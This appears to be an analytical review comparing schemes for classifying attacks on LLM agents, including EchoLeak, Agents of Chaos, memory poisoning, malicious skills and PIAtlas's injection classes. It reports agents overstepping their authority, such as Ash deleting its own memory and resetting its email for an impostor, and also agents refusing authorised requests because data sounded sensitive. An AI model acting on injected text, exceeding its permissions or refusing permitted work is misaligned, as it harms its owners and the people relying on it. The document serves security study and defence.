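The most destructive example began when a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password. Ash then mentioned in a public channel that a secret existed, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server. Asking for confirmation before a drastic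 step is sensible, but Ash asked the researcher who wanted the deletion instead of its owner. The owner had to reinstall the software.

Ash could also mistake a non-owner for the owner. When a researcher changed their Discord name to the owner's in a channel where Ash already knew them, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted them as the owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files holding its memory and character, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash send its contacts a false emergency warning about an invented person.

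Listing the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would make impersonation harder on Discord, as Shapira and colleagues point out, but other services may have no equivalent ID. It also would not have protected the email set-up, because the person who requested the reset was not pretending to be the owner.

The four categories don't describe this failure well. The reset exposed no data, used up no resources and relied on no known bias. Input manipulation comes closest, because a non-owner's order is text from someone without authority, which meets a literal definition of direct prompt injection. But prompt injection usually involves getting a model to treat data as an instruction or to override the instructions it already has. Ash was right to read the request as an instruction, and nobody had told it which instructions to accept from whom. A filter that looks for hidden commands would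 therefore not flag the request.

Shapira and colleagues say that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with and whom their actions affect. They think that without one, an agent tends to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. Some of the ambiguity came from the experiment itself, because the owners had told the agents to introduce themselves to members of the lab, and an owner might well want an assistant to help colleagues with small tasks.

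The program around the model often makes the problem worse by leaving out information the model needs. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of OpenClaw and three related systems and found that none gave the model a reliable user ID or a list of what the user may do. OpenClaw checked whether the sender was the owner, but used the result only to block certain tools. Its security policy assumes "one trusted operator", so its developers don't regard this as a fault. Ash evidently could see Discord IDs, so missing information doesn't explain every failure in the February study.

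Siu and colleagues then tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests. In one kind of pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which include emailing a client contact list to a colleague. The agent should comply if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. The memo's text is the same in both cases, so the right response depends only on the information the agent has about the author. Other pairs vary the permissions of the person asking.

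| What the program provides | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information about authors or permissions | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Information about both | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same information, plus a block on every unauthorised action | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Information about authority made the models much better at refusing unauthorised requests, but barely changed how often they completed authorised ones. With this information, Kimi K2.6, a newer version of the model behind Ash, refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed at most 61% of authorised ones. The researchers examined failures on authorised requests and found that in 22% of them, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, without mentioning permissions. Jarvis made a related mistake when it protected the Social Security number but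 not the email. It apparently judged the request by how sensitive it sounded and not by who was asking.

The block in the last row is an idealised check that is given the right answer in advance. For pairs that vary permissions, ordinary code could make the same check by looking up the user's permissions. For the memo, the program would also have to track which text led to the action, as CaMeL tries to do.

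Agents can also exceed their authority when only their user gives them instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on 286 tasks based on real incidents, such as an agent that posted in a forum when its user had only asked it to look there. The agents went beyond their instructions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, settings and software, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. It was higher under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). The rate was 14.0% for agents that consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% for those that didn't, though this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

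## Where the categories overlap and what they leave out

Ash's email reset in the Agents of Chaos study fits none of the four categories well, while EchoLeak fits two. Splitting the cases into parts helps to explain why.

The table below gives each attack's entry route, the weakness it exploited, its effect, and whom it harms. Several cases are demonstrations, so their last two columns describe what a real attack would do.

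| Case | Route in | Weakness used | Effect | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan competition | Emails, web pages and files the agent reads | The model follows text from people with no authority | A harmful action that the agent's reply conceals | The user |
| EchoLeak | An email to an employee | The same, plus gaps in a link filter and a list of trusted sites | Confidential text leaves the company | The employee's company |
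| Books from commercial models | A user's prompts | The model has memorised text, and its refusals don't always hold | Long passages of copyrighted books | Authors and publishers |
| Records from agent memory | A user's questions | The search ignores whose record it is | Other people's requests become visible | Those people |
| Shopping agents | Product listings and their order | The model prefers certain positions, labels and wordings | The agent buys a different product | The shopper and rival sellers |
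| 250 poisoned documents | Training data | Models can learn a rule from few examples | Gibberish after a trigger | Whoever relies on the model |
| Request floods | Ordinary access to a service | Computing capacity is limited | An outage | The provider and its customers |
| Altered tool servers | Tool descriptions and results | The agent completes whatever procedure the tool requires | Up to 658 times as much output | Whoever pays for the tokens |
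| Agents of Chaos | Chat, email and a shared document | The agents had no clear rule about whose orders count | Leaked mail, deleted files and endless scripts | The owners and people who wrote to them |

The category names come from different columns of the table, since input manipulation is a route and resource exhaustion is an effect. None of the four categories is based on who is harmed, although this affects who has a reason to fix the problem. In the first six rows, the people harmed mostly can't fix the weakness. A shopper can't retrain a shopping agent, and an author can't remove a novel from a model's parameters. But the provider of a flooded service can act, and has a reason to because it loses customers.

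### Why one attack can belong to two categories

Let $r(x)$ be the route of an attack $x$, and $e(x)$ its effect. Input manipulation and information extraction are then the sets

$$I=\{x : r(x)=\text{content the agent reads}\},$$

$$E=\{x : e(x)=\text{the attacker obtains protected data}\}.$$

The two conditions concern different properties, so an attack can satisfy both. EchoLeak is in both $I$ and $E$ because it arrived as an email and could steal data. Sorting attacks by a single property would reduce the overlap. Sorting by route alone would group EchoLeak with the Gray Swan attacks, but not with the 250 documents, which enter through training data.

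The overlap matters most when people count incidents. Suppose a company records 30 attacks under input manipulation and 20 under information extraction, with 12 recorded under both. It has had $30+20-12=38$ attacks, not 50. If its staff can choose only one category per attack, each category's total will depend on whether they classify attacks by how the attacker got in or by what the company lost.

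Many other schemes mix properties in the same way. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) also uses four categories: input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and protocol vulnerabilities. It puts memory poisoning under model compromise and retrieval poisoning under system and privacy attacks, although both plant text in a store that the agent later reads and neither has to change the model.

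*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) introduces a scheme called PIAtlas and compares 44 earlier schemes for classifying prompt injections and jailbreaks. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 at least partly describe how an attacker constructs the text. The other 709 describe something else, such as how the text reaches the model or what the attacker wants.

Baek and colleagues avoid forcing a choice by using separate fields to record the part of the agent an attack affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the type of agent on which researchers have tested it. Each field can hold several values. EchoLeak would get "confidentiality" in one field and the boundary between Copilot and outside content in another.

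These fields don't record the order of events. An attack that poisons an agent's memory to steal data in a later session gets the same labels as one that steals data first and then poisons the memory. An investigator would need the order to work out when the attack began and which records to distrust.

### One technique with several effects

Prompt injection can leak data, mislead a user or waste resources. It leaked data in EchoLeak, made an assistant hide an urgent email in the Gray Swan competition, and made safety checks many times slower in the guardrail study by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, where the injected text was planted. The harm depends on the agent's tools, data and budget, so a company that knows only that its agent is open to injection can't tell how much harm an attacker could do.

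*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates attack routes from attackers' goals. Its table matches eight routes with seven goals, and every route serves at least two goals. An attacker can steal data by five routes and corrupt the agent's behaviour by six. The table links resource abuse only to tools and cloud services, but results from Zhou, Wang and colleagues suggest that it should also link resource abuse to planted text.

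Dehghantanha further divides goals into enablers, which give the attacker more power, and outcomes, which are the final damage. Planting a backdoor is an enabler, and stealing data is an outcome. This division explains some overlaps that don't come from differences in naming. An attacker who poisons an agent's memory and later uses the poisoned memory to steal files has reached two goals, so two labels are correct.

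Because one technique can have several effects, a defence against one effect may not prevent the others. FIDES, Microsoft's system for labelling data, can stop an agent from sending a confidential file to a stranger, but it doesn't limit how long the agent works. A token budget does limit that, but it doesn't stop the agent from revealing a password in a short answer. Reliably stopping injection would prevent both effects, but no existing defence does so, and a company therefore has to limit each effect separately.

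### One signal with several meanings

A sudden rise in requests can mean that someone is trying to take a service down, a competitor is copying the model, a thief is using a stolen key, or the product has become popular. When ChatGPT failed in November 2023, OpenAI first suspected high demand and later blamed an attack.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software risks, groups several of these in its latest list for LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry "unbounded consumption" covers outages, unsustainable costs and the theft of a model by cloning it. All three become possible when an application doesn't limit how much people can use it, so grouping them is useful for prevention.

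The categorization is less useful once the requests are arriving, because each possible explanation for them calls for a different response. The owner of a stolen key should cancel it, while a company with many new customers should buy more capacity. Blocking the traffic ends a flood but doesn't undo the copying of a model, because the copier keeps the answers already collected.

The content of requests can help to distinguish attempts to copy a model from attempts to cause an outage. Anthropic identified copying campaigns partly because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt. Someone who only wants an outage can send anything and doesn't need to read the answers. A low volume of requests doesn't prove safety, since the MEXTRA attack recovered 50 records from an agent's memory with only 30 requests.

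### What the four categories leave out

**Missing authorisation.** In both MEXTRA's searches and Ash's email reset, nothing checked whether the person asking had permission. The four categories hide this shared fault because they put MEXTRA under information extraction, based on its effect, and have no good place for the reset. Classifying by weakness would put the two together, and permission checks would fix both.

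The closest entry in OWASP's LLM list is "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third this year. Infosecurity Magazine attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. These causes concern what an agent can do, but authorisation also depends on who is asking. An agent with the right permissions to delete its owner's email may still be wrong to do so when a colleague asks.

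**Malicious tools and skills.** *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who uploaded harmful skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. Some skills contained hidden instructions, which makes them a form of input manipulation. Others contained ordinary malware that made users' computers part of a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. A better injection filter would not stop this malware, because the user has already installed it and it doesn't have to deceive the model.

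In memory poisoning, the attacker's text enters an agent's memory through a normal route but may cause harm weeks later, in an unrelated task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) therefore also sorts attacks by when they take effect: within one run of the model, within one session, across sessions, or independently of sessions, as with a backdoor in the model's parameters.

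None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed, up to April 2026, tested the two slower kinds of attack. Researchers have since measured attacks on agent memory in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. But a test that starts every task with an empty memory would still miss such attacks.

**Spread between agents.** In the Agents of Chaos study, Ash sent another agent a link to rules that an attacker could edit. The four categories describe harm to one agent, but an attack that spreads can do far more damage than its success rate suggests. Suppose each hijacked agent passes the attacker's text to $m$ new agents, and each of those follows it with probability $p$. On average, it hijacks

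$$R=mp$$

others. With a success rate of 5% and ten contacts, $R$ is 0.5, and the attack soon dies out. With 40 contacts, $R$ is 2, so the number of newly hijacked agents doubles at each step until the attack runs out of new targets. Real agents share contacts and differ in how easily they can be fooled, so these numbers only illustrate the threshold at $R=1$.

Researchers have studied the spread of attacks less than attacks on single agents. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven layers and the four time periods, placing some in more than one cell. Six cells cover the slower attacks in the layers for groups of agents, outside suppliers and governance. These cells make up 21% of the grid but hold only nine of the 144 entries (6.3%). Baek and colleagues similarly found that most attacks in their selected studies targeted single agents.

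Ying and colleagues describe an ordinary software bug, CVE-2026-25253, in how OpenClaw handled connections to its control program. If a victim clicked a malicious link, the browser could send the attacker a token that worked like a login, and the attacker could then run commands on the victim's machine. The attack didn't need to change what the model read or exploit its preferences. The information extraction category would cover the theft of the token but not the bug that exposed it.

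Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, found old kinds of software flaws in both commercial agent products they tested in 2025. One product's list of permitted commands had gaps that let other commands run. The other kept data between sessions, which risked exposing one user's files to another. It also ran code that users had written for their own tools directly on the company's servers, without going through the model.

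An attack can also combine bugs and injections. In the first product, Eykholt and colleagues used hidden text in a bug report to make the agent exploit the gap in the command list. EchoLeak likewise combined planted instructions with two web bugs. An incident report that allows only the category "input manipulation" would omit the bugs, and the company might not fix them.

Some failures need no attacker. Ying and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's entire inbox after being told not to delete any emails. The program had shortened the context window during a long task and dropped that instruction. A classification of attacks does not cover such accidents, but a restriction on deleting mail would protect the user from both accidents and attackers.

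### Two cases under other schemes

Other schemes fill some of these gaps, but each suits different purposes. The table shows where EchoLeak and the shopping agents would go in six of these schemes. Damianakis and Psounis classify EchoLeak themselves, while most of the other placements are inferences from the schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Shopping agents | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
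| NIST taxonomy (2025) | An outsider who controls an email and wants private data | A seller who controls a listing and wants to influence a choice | Comparing studies |
| OWASP list for LLM applications (2026) | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling | No close match | Reporting incidents |
| OWASP list for agentic applications (2026) | Hijacking of the agent's goal | No close match | Reporting incidents |
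| Chu's seven layers | Tool execution | Foundation model | Assigning defences |
| Four-layer survey | Perception | Brain or perception | Assigning defences |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation and social engineering | Outside its scope | Planning tests |

### NIST: the attacker's goal and knowledge

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) classifies attacks by when they happen in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. EchoLeak happens after deployment, and its attacker wants private data, controls an email and can't query the victim's Copilot. The attacker's knowledge is harder to classify, because Aim's researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used but had spent about three months studying the product.

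Separating an attacker's goals from their knowledge makes it easier to see when two results aren't comparable. For example, the Gray Swan participants knew far more about their targets than a stranger emailing a company usually does, so their success rates don't directly predict how often a stranger's emailed attack would work.

The shopping agents fit less well because the scheme is built around an attacker. A seller who invents a clinical trial can fill that role, because the seller controls a product listing and wants to make the agent's choice less reliable, which is a violation of integrity. A seller who truthfully rewrites a title is a doubtful case. If a product happens to be in the position the agent favours, there is no attacker, but the shopper may still get a worse product.

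The taxonomy has also changed as AI systems have. Cisco, which helped write the 2025 edition, explains that the previous one concentrated on predictive AI, or models that make predictions from past data. That edition grouped attacks under availability, integrity and privacy. The 2025 edition adds misuse as a category for generative AI.

### OWASP: reporting incidents

The 2026 list for LLM applications replaced the 2025 edition in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency come first. The other seven, in order, are risks from suppliers, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in how systems store and search text as embeddings, and improper output handling. EchoLeak fits at least three of these entries. It used prompt injection to disclose sensitive information, and it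 worked because Copilot's program displayed an image address it should have removed, which is improper output handling.

Like the four categories, the list overlaps because it mixes different kinds of entry. Prompt injection is a technique, disclosure is an effect, and excessive agency is a design fault. The overlap does little harm if a company may record several entries for one incident. The entries also include advice on prevention, and OWASP links them to other schemes, including NIST's and the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, so a company can translate its records into those schemes.

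OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, covers most of what the four categories miss. It has entries for identity and privilege abuse, compromised tools and suppliers, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to others. Claw Times reports that OWASP filed one breach at Mexican government agencies under two entries from the 2025 LLM list and one from the agentic list. The attackers used Claude as a tool against the agencies, so entries written for faulty or hijacked agents don't describe the breach very well.

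Neither list has an obvious entry for the shopping agents' biases. "Misinformation" comes closest, because it covers false or unsupported output that influences a decision, and an agent may give a poor reason for buying the wrong product. But a preference for products in the top row involves no false statement, so a company that used only these lists would have nowhere to record it.

For the first time, OWASP ranked the LLM risks partly by counting incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail, and built classifiers to sort them. According to Respan, the incident record made up a quarter of the ranking's weight and a vote by practitioners made up the rest, so the order mostly reflects professional opinion.

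Prompt injection ranked first in OWASP's top ten, although it would have missed the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clear cases reach public databases. Overlap between categories may also lower the count. Public records often show what a company lost but not how the attacker got in, so a classifier could easily label an injection that leaked data as disclosure. If each incident received only one label, the count for prompt injection would be too low.

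Comparisons between years also need care, because the scope of an entry can change. Invicti, another security company, notes that prompt injection now covers attacks that persist in memory, and that data and model poisoning now covers the subversion of fine-tuning. A company's count could rise from one year to the next only because the entry covers more. Recording the edition along with the entry would prevent some misleading comparisons.

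### Layers: where to put a defence

Chu argues that sorting attacks by type doesn't help a designer decide where to put a defence. A tiny change to a model's numerical input and a poisoned document in an agent's memory are both "adversarial inputs", but the designer has to fix the first in the model and the second in the memory system. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers: foundation model, cognition, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, outside ecosystem and governance.

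Chu also offers a proof that a control in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on incoming messages can't detect a backdoor in the model's parameters. But most of the attacks in the nine cases involve more than one layer. EchoLeak began with an email but could send data out only when the answer was displayed, so a strict filter on the display would have stopped the theft without recognising the email as malicious.

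The grid is most useful for finding gaps. Of its 28 cells, seven have no published defence, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. Chu's search mostly excluded industry reports, so companies may already use defences that the grid doesn't show.

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, use four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. They put prompt injection in perception because the agent takes in the text. Chu puts it in tool execution, because an agent often reads the text through a tool and then acts on it. EchoLeak therefore falls in a different layer in each survey.

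The choice also affects conclusions about which topics have been studied. Hossain and colleagues found that 66% of 85 papers dealt with perception and only 4.7% with action, and they say this doesn't match the risks in practice. Chu, however, lists tool execution as one of the most heavily studied layers. Some of this disagreement comes from where the surveys put prompt injection. Many prompt injection papers study how planted text leads to harmful actions, so the 4.7% alone isn't evidence that researchers have neglected such actions.

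Classifying by layer suits the shopping agents better than the OWASP lists do, but their biases still don't fit in a single layer. The preference for known brands probably comes from the model's training. The preferred position changes with how the program presents the products, so it is partly a matter of perception. A developer could therefore train the model differently and also shuffle the products before the model receives them.

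### PIAtlas: the parts of an injection

Damianakis and Psounis classify only how an attacker constructs the injected text. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. While keeping this goal, the attacker can vary six things about the text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easy it is to inspect, the reason for complying, the situation the model thinks it is in, and the form of the response. Each of these is a class, and an injection can belong to several. The classes divide into 34 techniques.

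EchoLeak's email fits both instruction manipulation and social engineering, because it worded its instruction as if for a human reader and gave a false compliance reason for not mentioning the email. Neither class covers the Markdown image or the Teams service, without which the attack would have needed a click. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that in many of the 13 incidents they examined, the decisive trick was how the text or data travelled rather than how the attacker worded the injection.

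The scheme doesn't cover the shopping agents because an ordinary listing contains no instruction that competes with the user's. A false expert recommendation uses the same kind of persuasion as some injections, but that alone doesn't make it an injection.

PIAtlas is more useful for finding what a test has missed. The researchers classified the attacks in existing benchmarks and in a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The table gives the share of attacks that changed each part.

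| Part changed | AgentDojo | All benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The instruction | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source | 94% | 35% | 76% |
| Ease of inspection | 8% | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | 89% | 29% | 67% |
| The situation | 0% | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the response | 0% | 8% | 12% |

The competition sample and the benchmark differ most in attacks that disguise the text, for example by encoding or rewording it. These made up 69% of the competition sample but only 5% of the benchmark attacks. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that people who face a working defence choose methods that benchmarks rarely test. A filter that does well on AgentDojo could still fail against disguised text.

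Part of the contrast comes from one benchmark, ASB, which supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark attacks and used only two of the six classes. Without ASB, the share of benchmark attacks that give a reason to comply would rise from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the competition's 67%. The share that use disguised text would rise only to about 9%, so the gap between the benchmarks and the competition is more convincing there. But the evidence comes from a single competition. Only about 2% of submissions to it and a similar one succeeded, so the percentages mainly reflect what attackers tried and are weak evidence of what worked.

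AgentDojo also has no attacks that misrepresent the agent's situation, such as telling it that it is in a simulation. A good test should include them because, although they were rare in LLMail-Inject, one simulation template worked on nine models in the Gray Swan competition. Including them matters most when testing trained models and filters, which have to resist the text itself. CaMeL depends less on an attack's wording because its checks apply to the agent's actions.

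### Whether people classify attacks alike

A scheme is useful for comparing reports only if different people put the same attack in the same place. Hossain and colleagues tested this by having a second reviewer classify 15 of their 85 papers. The two reviewers agreed 94% of the time on the type of vulnerability. To allow for chance, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

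where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They report a kappa of 0.88, which implies that the reviewers would have agreed about half the time by chance. On whether a paper presented an attack, a defence or a framework, they agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93.

These scores are high, but they come from only 15 papers. With one judgement per paper, the two highest possible rates are 100% and 93%, so the reported 94% and 98% suggest that the reviewers may have made several judgements per paper. They also classified research papers, which usually explain their attacks in detail, so agreement on short incident reports could be much lower.

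Chu classified all the papers alone and did not formally measure agreement. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 8,663 attacks. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched with an F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect. (The F1 score penalises both missing and unnecessary labels.)

The class score is less impressive than it looks, because almost every attack belongs to instruction manipulation. A program that gave every benchmark attack that label would score about 0.68. The actual score is much better, but it compares a model's labels with those of one of the scheme's inventors. None of these checks had independent people sort the same incidents under several schemes, so they can't show which scheme people would apply most consistently.
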